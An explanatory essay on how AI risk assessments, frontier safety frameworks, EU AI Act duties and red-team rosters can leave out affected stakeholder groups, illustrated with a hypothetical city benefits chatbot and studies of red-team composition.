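# Finding the stakeholder groups that AI risk assessments leave out

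## How AI risk assessments decide whose risks to consider

An AI risk assessment is a documented judgement of what harm an AI system could do, to whom, and how likely and severe that harm is. Companies write them before releasing a system, public agencies write them before using one, and in some places the law requires them. Every assessment covers some of the people at risk, if only as "the public", but any assessment can miss others, and a group that nobody has named is unlikely to get its own tests or safeguards.

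To illustrate the vocabulary, suppose a city puts a chat assistant on its website that helps residents apply for housing benefit. The assistant answers questions, fills in the form, and gives the caseworker an estimate of whether the applicant qualifies. The city bought it from a software firm, which built it on a general-purpose language model from a frontier lab, one of the few companies that train the most capable models.

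A stakeholder group is a set of people who can affect a system or be affected by it, whether or not they use it. Applicants and caseworkers are easy to identify, but landlords waiting for the rent are also stakeholders, as are applicants' children, who will never use the assistant but may lose their home if its estimate is wrong. The threat model is the part of a risk assessment that sets out who or what could cause harm, by what route and to whom. One entry in the city's threat model might be that the assistant misreads a family's answers in Somali and rates them ineligible, and a hurried caseworker accepts the rating. A red team is a group of people or models whose job is to look for harmful behaviour in a system before or after release, and the roster is the list of its members. Even if someone thinks to include the Somali entry in the threat model, it will probably go untested if nobody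 on the city's roster reads Somali.

### Where a group can drop out

The choice of harm categories comes first and shapes every later step. If the firm's list is "security, privacy, offensive language", a wrongful refusal of benefits fits no category, and the families affected are left out without anyone deciding to exclude them. Categories can also be lost in a much larger assessment. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, all of which the 2025 edition had addressed. They wanted to concentrate on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leave the broader concerns to other bodies such as a UN scientific panel. That is a respectable reason, but a reader who treats the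 report as a full account of AI risk will now learn about fewer of the people whom biased systems hurt.

The next step is deciding whom to ask. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists the outsiders whose feedback helps the company identify risks: academic researchers, independent domain experts, industry bodies, and government agencies in the United States and Europe. It later adds that OpenAI may seek input from unspecified "other stakeholders". The listed groups are sensible choices for questions about nerve agents, but they are less likely to have the local knowledge a benefits office needs, such as the fact that grandchildren in one district of the city type for their grandparents.

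An assessment can still overlook a group it meant to include because of the languages and data used in testing. Suppose the firm tests the assistant on 1,000 past applications, 950 in the majority language and 50 in Somali, and it gets 4 per cent of the majority-language forms wrong and 40 per cent of the Somali ones. That makes 38 errors plus 20, or 58 in all, an overall error rate of 5.8 per cent. If the contract allows 6 per cent, the assistant passes. The Somali speakers' higher error rate shows up only if the testers treat them as a subgroup, a part of the tested population whose results are reported separately. Even that would miss residents who never managed to apply, because they have no past applications to test on.

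Reporting by subgroup also requires knowing who belongs to each subgroup. Language is easy to record, but ethnic origin and disability are harder because EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the EU's AI Act and loosens the restriction a little. Under the original Act, only the makers of high-risk systems could process sensitive data to find and correct bias. Now the organisations that use those systems may do so too, as may the makers and users of other AI systems, provided the processing is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic data, would work. Legislators had products like the city's in mind, citing eligibility and risk-scoring tools that can keep certain groups from public services. The new provision permits checks for bias but does not require them.

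Finally, an assessment sets a threshold for action, which is how bad a result must be before anyone does something about it. The 6 per cent in the firm's contract was one such threshold. OpenAI's May 2026 framework covers risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. Those figures illustrate OpenAI's definition and do not strictly bound it, but counting total harm per incident gives more weight to large groups. An incident that killed every member of a community of forty would fall short of the figure for deaths, and ten thousand wrongful refusals, each a separate decision, would hardly count as a single incident.

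OpenAI's older framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets a stricter test. OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May. Under it, the company tracks frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability qualifies only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Refusing benefits to people who qualify for them is plausible, measurable, and severe for the families affected, but it isn't novel, because bureaucracies did it long before AI.

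### Frontier safety frameworks and impact assessments

Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a developer plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. The 2026 versions cover a few categories of large-scale harm. OpenAI lists cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and AI that speeds up research enough to threaten international security. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, also focuses on severe risks from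 high-impact capabilities.

The order of work strongly affects who appears in these documents. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an assessment that includes systematically identifying risks, analyzing what the model can do, and explicitly deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Such an assessment studies capabilities, which become dangerous when someone misuses them, so the only people the labs describe with any care are attackers. Anthropic distinguishes individuals with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, from a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs. OpenAI separates novices from experts. Neither company's thresholds describe the victims in this way. Anthropic compares the scale of the worst biological weapons to COVID-19, and OpenAI gives a number of deaths and a dollar amount. OpenAI's May 2026 framework never names an affected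 population.

For pandemics, there is a good argument for treating the public as one group. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to culture a pathogen protects everyone the pathogen might have reached, and the lab would gain little by listing them. The argument is weaker for more selective harms, such as a manipulation campaign that targets people by language or religion. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, but whether monitors notice a campaign in a language with few speakers depends on whether someone has considered those speakers.

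Safeguards can also put some people at a disadvantage. Anthropic filters dangerous biology content but exempts trusted users, and a researcher at an obscure institute may find it harder to get an exemption than one at a famous university. A threat model that includes only attackers and the general public has no category for researchers disadvantaged in this way.

The labs work on more ordinary harms outside their frontier frameworks. Anthropic covers them in its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google DeepMind presents its framework as a complement to Google's wider responsibility practices. A benefit applicant's absence from a frontier framework therefore means that its capability thresholds and the accompanying safeguards were not designed with her in mind, but it doesn't show that the lab has overlooked her. External consultation is also unlikely to bring her into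 the framework. Google DeepMind involves external parties "where required or appropriate", and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April version, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

An impact assessment starts instead with the people a system could affect. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) set out a detailed procedure in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI*, written for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The project team first describes the system and its setting, and lists the stakeholders and the rights at stake. It then uses a questionnaire to turn this into a provisional level of risk. Next, the team engages stakeholders in five steps: it analyses who they are, reflects on how its own position shapes what it notices,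 sets an objective, chooses a method, and revisits its earlier work in light of what people said. In the impact assessment itself, the team and stakeholders look together for harms the team had missed, judge the severity of those harms and plan how to address them.

For the city's assistant, a team following this procedure would ask who in the city stands to lose from a wrong estimate, which testing for weapons knowledge cannot reveal. The procedure's weakness is that the provisional level of risk, which guides how much engagement is proportionate, partly depends on the team's own first list of stakeholders. A team that has overlooked Somali-speaking tenants may rate the project as low-risk and plan a light consultation, in which nobody mentions them. The team can correct the mistake by going back over the earlier work, but only if someone involved knows about it.

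### What law and standards require

The EU's AI Act makes part of this binding law and divides the work between two parties. The provider, in the example the software firm, develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, in this case the city, uses the system under its own authority. The assistant counts as high-risk under the Act because it helps decide who is eligible for public benefits.

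*Article 9*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires providers of high-risk systems to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. They must also consider whether the system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, "as appropriate, other vulnerable groups". The firm must therefore consider applicants' children because of their age, but Somali speakers only if it judges that appropriate. It doesn't have to consult either group. The article also covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. If the city closes its benefits counter because the website now has an assistant, residents without internet access lose out, and redesigning the assistant wouldn't help them. The firm could plausibly argue that it doesn't have to consider them.

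The lab that trained the underlying model is not the provider of the assistant. The amended Act requires the lab to agree in writing with the firm on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. Labs also have legal duties for their most capable models. OpenAI wrote its May 2026 framework to meet those duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

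*Article 27*, in the European Commission's edition, makes deployers responsible for naming the affected groups. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring and some kinds of insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must assess its impact on fundamental rights. The assessment must include "the categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" in the specific context, and the specific risks to them. The deployer must then notify the regulator of the results. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment by itself or the provider, which saves work but carries over any gaps in that assessment.

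The city can comply with the Act without talking to any of these people when it draws up its list. *Recital 96* suggests that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups where appropriate, but recitals explain a law and do not create duties. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer confederation CECU, criticises the article for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has asked for clear and consistent guidance on how to carry out the assessments.

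The Digital Omnibus may make it easier for deployers to list affected groups less thoroughly. Under the original Article 27, the rights assessment complemented the data protection assessment that many deployers already perform. The new wording lets deployers cross-refer to the data protection assessment, or copy in the relevant parts, where it already meets one of the obligations. This reduces duplication, but a data protection assessment centres on people whose data the system processes, and residents who gave up on the form may have left no data.

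Other instruments go further on consultation but are not binding by themselves. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method, which grew out of the proposal by Leslie and colleagues, was adopted in 2024 as non-binding guidance and includes stakeholder engagement as one of its components. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and recommends that organisations collect and use feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed a system. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on assessing a system's effects on individuals and societies, and an organisation has to follow it only if a contract or some other rule requires it. OpenAI cites the NIST framework among the influences on its own framework, which does not name an affected group.

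The binding duties in Articles 9 and 27 do not apply yet. The European Union postponed their original start date of 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Both articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including benefit eligibility and credit scoring. For high-risk AI in regulated products, Article 9 applies from 2 August 2028. A bank's credit scorer launched before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, while systems already in service that are intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. If the city launched its assistant tomorrow and the firm made no significant change to the design, the city would not have to list the affected groups under Article 27 for more than three and a half years.

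## What counts as leaving a group out, and as finding it

An assessment omits a group if the group is missing from it even though the system poses a distinct risk to that group. A group can be on the list of affected groups and still be missing from other parts of the assessment. For example, a city could list Somali-speaking tenants and still learn nothing about its housing assistant's errors in Somali. A risk is distinct if tests and safeguards designed for everyone else would probably miss it, because it reaches the group by another route or is much more likely or more severe for its members. An assessment that never mentions left-handed tenants does not omit them in this sense, as long as the assistant treats them like other tenants.

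### Four kinds of omission

In the simplest case, nobody names the group. Taylor, Vollmer and colleagues (2025) read 194 British government documents on technology policy for *Who's at stake?*. The word "stakeholder" appeared in 141 of them, and 81 per cent of those used it at least once without indicating who the stakeholders were. Fewer than half mentioned a specific type of stakeholder. Half of the citations in the 194 documents were to the British government, and 7 per cent were to civil society.

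Assessors may also name a group and never consult it. Something close to this happened to the Makushi, an indigenous people in Guyana. The government and international companies want more timber, gold and fish from their region. Planners almost certainly know that people live there, but Ulrich and Reynolds (2020) describe many land-use projects that affect the Makushi without directly involving them.

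A group can be consulted but not measured. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a district full of sensors on Toronto's waterfront and promised homes for people of all income levels. Hundreds of residents came to the public meetings. But McCord and Becker (2019) point out in *Sidewalk and Toronto* that the planners counted a home as affordable if it cost less than the market rate, whereas housing advocates generally set the limit at 30 per cent of a household's income. If the market rent were $2,000 a month, a flat at $1,800 would meet the planners' definition but take half the income of a household earning $3,600 a month. More than a third of Toronto's residents could not afford market rents, and the project could have met its housing target without anyone checking whether they could afford to live there.

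Finally, assessors can measure a risk and do nothing about it. Suppose the firm behind the housing assistant does report its results by language, sees that the assistant handles the Somali forms badly, and launches it anyway because the firm has met its contract. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), a study of practice in AI companies, describes how conflicts with commercial interests can delay or prevent a company's response to a harm it has identified.

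A group can be left out even when someone listened to it or tested for it. Werner Ulrich, a social scientist whose method appears below, argues that people who include something but fail to consider it adequately have in effect excluded it. The four kinds are still worth separating because they need different remedies. For example, more interviews would have done little for Toronto's poorer renters, who needed a different definition of "affordable".

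### When a method has caught an omission

Anyone who promotes a method for finding overlooked groups will have examples of groups found with it. An example counts as a caught omission only if a record from before the method was used shows that the assessment left the group out, people using the method then identified the group, and evidence confirms that the system poses a distinct risk to it.

Suppose the city's list of affected groups, dated 1 March, contains applicants, caseworkers and landlords. In April someone interviews the staff of a tenants' advice centre, who mention that grandchildren type for their grandparents. In May the testers try 200 forms filled in this way and find 30 errors, a rate of 15 per cent against 4 per cent for ordinary forms. The interviews count as having found an omitted group because the grandparents face a higher risk of error. Had the testers found only 8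 errors, also 4 per cent, the grandparents would face the same risk as everyone else, and adding them to the list would not count as finding an omission.

Different kinds of omission have to be checked against different records. If assessors named a group but didn't consult it, the relevant record is a roster or a list of meetings. If they consulted the group but didn't measure the risk to it, the relevant record is a test plan. If they measured the risk and ignored it, there is no omission left to find, because they already have the evidence and only have to decide whether to act on it.

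For every kind of omission, whether someone found the omitted group is a separate question from whether the assessment changed. Managers can ignore a good finding, or add a group after one critical newspaper article without checking anything. In Toronto, the developers raised the share of affordable homes to 40 per cent after criticism from the community organisation ACORN and a report by the project's own fellows, but they kept the market-based definition of affordability. Someone who looked only for change would call this a success, although the assessment still did not measure what the poorest renters could pay.

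Cases prove little about a method unless there is a dated list of the groups identified before it was used. With that list, anyone can count the groups the method added. Without it, we have to rely on people's memories, which can change once a group's problem is public and looks obvious. The assessors have a reason to say they already knew about the group, and the method's promoters have a reason to deny that anyone did. Promoters also choose which cases to report, and they are unlikely to choose a workshop that named only groups already on the list.

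A document that refers only to "a range of stakeholders" is too vague to show whether any particular group was included. A published record can also mislead, since a company may have tested for a group and left the results out of its report. A group's absence from a report therefore shows only that it was left out of the document, which is a weaker finding than showing that it was left out of the work behind it.

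### The argument for considering everyone affected

All of this assumes that assessors should consider people who are neither their customers nor their users. The best-known argument for doing so comes from democratic theory. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray state the principle as the claim that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. They trace it to the Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all, and to the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who applied it to government decisions.

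For risk assessment the argument can aim lower and ask only for consideration:

1. A decision to use a system can harm people who had no part in making it.
2. Each person's interests count equally.
3. Being a customer, a citizen or a neighbour is not in itself a reason for counting someone's interests. It matters only as a sign of how strongly the decision affects that person.
4. So assessors who consider a harm to one person should also consider a similar harm to anyone else the decision affects.

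The first premise is hard to deny. A firm owes its customers what their contracts promise, but those contracts don't entitle it to ignore harm to other people, so it can't reject the second premise just by saying that it owes more to its customers.

The third premise needs more support, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin provides it for the case of neighbours in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*. He argues that the reason for neighbours to make decisions together is that they tend to deal with each other more often, over a wider range of matters, more deeply and with more certainty. In a country sealed off from the world, as Japan largely was before American warships arrived in the 1850s, the border would enclose nearly everyone the government affected. Distance no longer isolates people in this way, so nearness has become a poor guide to how people deal with each other. By the same reasoning,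 a lab in California cannot disregard a tenant in another country merely because she is far away and has never heard of the lab.

Goodin writes about who should vote, and he leaves open which matters a vote should settle. The step from voting to risk assessment is still small. Fung and Gray recognise weaker forms of the principle, such as a duty on decision makers to review the effects on people's interests. They also suggest using it as a "tripwire" that gives a reason to investigate when a decision damages someone's important interests and she has no way to influence it.

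The usual objection is that the list then has no end. A wrong estimate by the housing assistant affects the applicant, and then her landlord, the landlord's bank and the bank's shareholders. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) raises the question of whether everyone is a stakeholder once an AI system faces the public. Goodin accepted something similar in a 2007 article, arguing that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might possibly affect them. He included everyone possibly affected because who is actually affected depends on what gets decided, so it can't be used to choose who decides. Assessors have much the same problem. They can't start from the people a system will actually harm, because finding those people is part of the job.

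Dahl took the problem seriously. He recalled a friend in Latin America who said, half joking, that his people should vote in United States elections because the results affected them so much. One way to shorten the list is to count only essential interests in self-development and self-determination, as Warren does in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*. This would include the family's home and leave out the shareholders' dividend. Another way is to give people influence in proportion to their stake, which Angell and Huseby discuss in *The All Affected Principle* as a rule for weighting votes.

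Risk assessors have an easier task than designers of elections because they don't need an entry for every person. People who face the same risk by the same route can share one, as the whole public can for a pandemic. The length of the list therefore depends on the number of distinct risks, which is large but manageable if assessors also set a minimum severity. Assessors still need a way to tell when the list is complete, and a later section covers how to estimate the number of groups still missing.

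Another objection is that being affected is the wrong criterion. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) tests a definition from value-sensitive design, a school of software design. Under this definition, a stakeholder is anyone who uses a system or feels its effects, and designers should value every stakeholder's perspective. The test case is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The owner of a private prison qualifies as a stakeholder because he profits if the software exaggerates the risk and judges jail more people. An elected legislator whom the software doesn't affect does not qualify, even though she decides whether courts may use it.

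Both results look wrong, but much of the problem comes from taking "consider" to mean "give a say". An assessment of that software should mention the prison owner, because someone who profits from its errors belongs in the threat model, but it needn't invite him to help design the software. The legislator counts as a stakeholder again if the term includes people who can affect a system as well as those it affects.

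### Ranking stakeholders, or asking who has no voice

No team can consult everyone on its list, so many use a theory from management research to choose. *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) identifies stakeholders by three attributes. A stakeholder has power if it can get the outcome it wants, legitimacy if its claim is rightful by social norms or law, and urgency if its claim is critical and cannot wait. Having one, two or all three of these attributes gives seven possible types of stakeholder. The more attributes managers perceive in a stakeholder, the more salient it is to them.

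This is plausible as a description of whom managers notice, but risky as a rule for whom they should notice. A manager at the city might score the housing assistant's stakeholders as follows.

| Stakeholder group | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | Yes, controls the product | Yes, has a contract | Yes, has a launch date | 3 |
| Landlords | Yes, have lawyers | Yes, the tenants owe them rent | Yes, the rent is due | 3 |
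| Caseworkers | Yes, have a union | Yes, work for the city | No | 2 |
| Somali-speaking applicants | No | Yes, have a right to apply | No, nobody has complained | 1 |
| Applicants' children | No | Yes, could lose their home | No, nobody has complained | 1 |

If the city has time for three consultations, it will meet the firm, the landlords and the caseworkers. The families at the bottom of the ranking have the most to lose, but they score badly on urgency because their complaints haven't reached the manager, and people who can't use the form are the least likely to complain. Speaking up may not help them much either, since Mitchell and colleagues compared stakeholders who have urgency alone to "mosquitoes buzzing in the ears". A busy office would see a family whom the assistant has wrongly rated ineligible the same way, because the family would have an insistent claim but, on paper, no entitlement.

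Some evidence suggests that companies choose this way. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* found that whether a system affected people made no difference to whether the company involved them, and that companies neglected harms that had no financial impact.

Researchers have adjusted the three attributes in several ways, but not all of the changes help the powerless. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, keeps power and urgency but sets legitimacy aside because the field is too new to have settled whose claims are rightful. That would remove the families' only point in the city's table. Ajmani and colleagues use only legitimacy, which they define as a moral or contractual obligation to the person. This excludes the prison owner. They include the legislator because voters elected her, but having authority over a system doesn't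 mean being owed an obligation.

*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) adds a fourth criterion, how badly a project could damage a stakeholder's interests. This is the most promising fix, but only if harm does more than add a point to a group's score. Landlords can lose money too, so their score would rise from three to four while the children's rose from one to two, and the landlords would still rank higher. The criterion works better if any group that faces severe harm gets a hearing, whatever its score.

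In the 1980s Ulrich developed critical systems heuristics, a set of twelve questions that expose a plan's boundary, meaning the facts and interests that its makers treat as relevant. *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (Ulrich, 2022) sets out nine questions about the people involved, such as whose interests the plan serves, who can change the measure of success and who counts as an expert. The other three are about people whom the plan affects but doesn't involve: who speaks for them, what chance they have to object in their own terms, and how anyone will reconcile their idea of an improvement with the planners'.

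Every question comes in two forms, one about what is and one about what ought to be. For example, when the city plans its assistant, nobody speaks for residents without internet access, but perhaps the clerk who used to run the benefits counter ought to. The difference between the two answers gives the city something definite to fix. This approach identifies people by their lack of power, and there is a moral reason to want that. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) argue that people who depend on others' decisions about an AI system, and have no say in them, are at risk of domination by those who decide.

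Ulrich himself says that no method can identify the right boundary. One student who had used his questions in interviews told him that people found them wordy and inaccessible. He replied that a short version is enough for most people once they understand the intent. A more serious problem is that a team can only name groups it can think of. McCord and Becker applied the questions to Toronto, but they drew on press coverage and on critics who had already objected to the housing plans. The questions helped them organise known complaints but did not catch the omission. A sensible team would use the salience ranking to predict who will be heard if nobody intervenes, and then put Ulrich's last three questions to people outside the team.

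### Hard cases

Some groups exist only in relation to one system. Residents who gave up halfway through the assistant's form have no association or census category, and most of them don't know about each other. The future tenants of Toronto's waterfront did not exist as a group until someone proposed the district. Such people still count as a stakeholder group, because the definition requires only that the system affects them. Young Black athletes in heart screening, discussed later, show that a combination of ordinary traits can also matter for one particular test. In practice, nobody can invite the people who give up on a form until they have already done so, so the evidence has to come from a pilot or from records of abandoned forms.

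Naming a group can also put it in danger. Ajmani and colleagues mention online mental health communities that may not want outsiders to discover them. In the city, the group might be tenants without immigration papers, who could lose far more than a benefit if a public document described where they live and how they apply. The city can often describe the risk without describing the people, for instance as "harm to anyone whose address reaches another agency". It can also ask an advice centre to speak for them and keep the details in a confidential, dated file that an independent auditor may read. The published assessment would then leave them out deliberately, and a critic who read only that version would be wrong to call it an omission.

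Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that we cannot affect people who live several generations from now. A familiar reason for such a view is that large decisions change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so someone born in 2150 cannot complain that a decision made her worse off if she would not have existed without it. By contrast, Arrhenius (2015), in *Democracy for the 21th Century*, worries about a "presentist bias" in which only living voters count while later generations carry the burdens, as with climate change.

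Arrhenius's argument is the stronger one for risk assessment. An assessor who expects a system to leave poisoned land behind can record that whoever lives there will fall ill, without knowing who they will be or whether they would otherwise have existed. Tännsjö's argument has more force against giving future people a vote. Even when an assessment includes future people, nobody can measure harm to them yet, so the evidence must come from forecasts, and a method that names them will seldom meet the standard for a caught omission.

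The definition of a stakeholder group covers only people, so it excludes animals. Douglas and colleagues also count only human agents as stakeholders, whereas Ulrich wants someone to speak for non-human nature. The narrower definition keeps the subject manageable, but it doesn't follow from the all-affected argument. An animal can suffer from a decision, and the argument's second premise excludes animals only because it refers to each person's interests. An assessor who thinks that animals count could apply the same three-part test to them. For example, the safety file for a self-driving car might list pedestrians and cyclists but no animals. If a vet points out the risk to hedgehogs, and trials show that the car brakes for a child but not for a hedgehog, the vet has found an omission, even if hedgehogs aren't called a stakeholder group.

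## Who serves on AI red teams and whether it changes what they find

A red team can name only the groups its members think of, so an obvious remedy is to recruit a wider range of people. But adding a Somali speaker to the city's team may not be enough. She could miss the housing assistant's errors in Somali if she was told to test for something else, and the errors she did report might be rejected by a reviewer who can't read Somali.

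### Who has served

Few red-teaming reports describe the people who took part, as Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) noted in *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study. An early exception is *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, an Anthropic study in which Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 crowdworkers in the United States, people who do small online jobs for pay, to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white, ten Black, three Asian and one Hispanic. Nobody was under 25, two were 65 or older, and 106 reported no disability.

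The survey is a poor guide to whose ideas shaped the results. About 50 people made roughly 80 per cent of the 38,961 attempts, an average of more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. The survey counted each respondent equally, however many attempts they had made, and nearly two-thirds of the workers didn't answer it. The researchers collected the data anonymously, so they couldn't check whether, say, older workers tried different things from younger ones.

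For GPT-5, OpenAI relied more on specialists. More than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on the model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with it. OpenAI's priorities included violent attacks, biological weapons, ways around the model's safeguards, and malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. To study violent attacks, it chose 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security. Those backgrounds suit the topic, but none of these four priorities starts from a group that the model might harm.

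In its account of the red-teaming, OpenAI doesn't say which languages the testers spoke or where they lived. The company ran automated tests for forbidden content in several languages and had translators prepare a general knowledge exam in 13. Neither shows whether any tester could have used the model as a Somali-speaking tenant would. OpenAI may know more about its testers than it has published, and other labs' cards may disclose more.

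The GPT-5 testing did point to a problem for one vulnerable group. Microsoft's red team, with more than 70 of the company's own security and safety experts, tested for 18 kinds of harm and concluded that the model could respond better to some people in mental or emotional distress. The team hadn't caught an omission by OpenAI, which had seen similar results with earlier models. In *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that October, OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI was already consulting clinicians in August, so Microsoft's testers may deserve little of the credit.

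Software now does much of the red-teaming. Microsoft's team used an automated tool to hold almost a million conversations with GPT-5. For GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, OpenAI ran new rounds of automated red-teaming alongside internal and external tests. A full list of the human testers would therefore describe less of the work than it would have in 2022.

### Who decides whom to test for

Testers seldom have a clear idea of whom they are protecting. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China, two of them women, who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Few used research on users to decide which harms to look for. When asked whom they were trying to protect, one named teenagers, another said only the customers of the company's shopping platform, and a third described people who believe others easily.

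Often someone else had already decided what the testers would look for. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, which government agencies and monitoring firms had compiled, and checked whether the bot would repeat them. At a social media company, four colleagues divided up a keyword list and discussed nothing beyond it. Testing from keyword lists catches slurs, but a wrongful refusal of a service needn't contain any forbidden word, so this testing misses people who are harmed mainly by refusals.

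Timing and management further limited the red teams' work. Red-teaming often began only after developers had built the software, when serious problems would be expensive to fix. On a weather service project, leaders told the testers to stop because they wanted the defending team to win. An engineer at a shopping platform said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, since regulators would go after the worst.

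Some companies chose their red teamers partly for convenience. One team consisted of four part-time interns. At another company, managers gradually gave women the job of checking AI-generated pornography, partly because they thought women were less likely to quit, but apparently not because of what women might notice.

Specialists are an imperfect substitute for the people at risk. Psychologists helped one company build a therapy chatbot, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI gave them standard psychological questionnaires. Another interviewee's company surveyed users and found that older people who had once received false information from its technology were unlikely to trust it again. The company could have run this survey regardless of who was on its red team.

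For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse the sets of test questions that much red-teaming relies on. All had a background in computer science, 15 were PhD students, and none had worked on red-teaming with an expert from outside the field. They tended to assess risks to a generic population without specifying whom a risk would affect, so they didn't consider young people or older adults separately.

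Ten of the 22 reused existing datasets, and so relied on other people's definitions of harm. One team built its own dataset about social stigmas by asking people for suggestions and reading earlier papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A tester in another country who reuses that dataset will be relying on that selection, probably without knowing about it.

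Only three of these 22 people worked in industry, and all of Ren and colleagues' interviewees worked in China, so the two studies can't show how common such habits are at the frontier labs. They do show that a team can recruit varied members and still let a manager, a client or whoever built an old dataset choose the groups.

### Trying different things and judging them differently

If a varied red team reports more failures than a uniform one, its members may have tried different things or judged the same answers more strictly. To find out which, the city could ask a group of Somali-speaking tenants and a group of software engineers to each hold 100 conversations with the housing assistant, in a language they share, and then ask both groups to judge all 200. If the tenants find 20 failures in each set and the engineers find 10 in each, the difference comes entirely from how they judge. If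 both groups find 20 failures in the tenants' conversations and 10 in the engineers', it comes from what they tried.

The remedy depends on where the difference lies. If it lies in judgement, the city can give the transcripts it already has to other readers, but if it lies in what people try, new readers won't help because the conversations that would have revealed the problems never took place.

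*STAR* comes fairly close to this design. Weidinger and colleagues recruited 313 US residents, of whom 225 attacked a proprietary model in English and 286 judged the results, with many doing both. Software wrote new instructions for each of the 8,360 conversations, randomly choosing which safety rule the tester should try to make the model break. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a target, such as Black people, women or Asian women. Members of the target group made about half of these attempts.

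Two annotators then rated each conversation on a four-point scale. They normally belonged to the target group, but the researchers also collected ratings from outsiders for comparison. If two ratings differed by two or more points, a third annotator read both explanations and gave a separate verdict.

Annotators from the target group were somewhat more likely than outsiders to decide that the model had broken the rule, at 45 per cent of cases against 39. (One sentence of the paper gives 30 per cent for outsiders, but its tables give 38 or 39.) The gap was wider for hate speech, at 50 per cent against 41. For stereotypes the figures were 44 and 41 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

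Members of the target group also seemed to object more often to indirect allusions and flattering stereotypes, while outsiders seemed to object more often when the model let a user's prejudiced remark pass. So the outsiders weren't simply more lenient, and a lab that used only members of the group might also miss some problems. These results need some caution because only 17 per cent of the conversations had ratings from both kinds of annotator, so much of the comparison is between people who read different conversations.

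*STAR* offers much less evidence that different people try different things. Testers from the target group got the model to break the assigned rule in 26 per cent of attempts, and outsiders did so in 29 per cent. If breaking any rule counts as a success, the figures are 41 and 35 per cent. Neither difference is statistically significant. However, two testers could succeed equally often and expose completely different problems, and Weidinger and colleagues didn't compare what the two kinds of tester tried. The testers also had limited room to differ, because the instructions fixed both the rule and the target.

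Instructions seem to have a large effect on what testers try. Weidinger and colleagues sampled conversations from their own study (*STAR*), Anthropic's 2022 exercise and a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, and sorted them into 20 themes. A theme centred on gender and racial bias, especially about women, accounted for 25 per cent of the *STAR* sample, 4 per cent of Anthropic's and 1 per cent of DEF CON's. The three exercises used different people and models, but the most likely explanation for such a large gap is that *STAR*'s instructions asked for exactly this kind of bias.

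The same comparison included 3,165 conversations that ordinary users of a chatbot had flagged as going wrong. Advice and recommendations made up 30 per cent of those, but less than 2 per cent of each red-teaming sample. Whoever they are, testers who set out to make a model misbehave may rarely come across everyday problems such as a tenant getting bad advice about her benefit.

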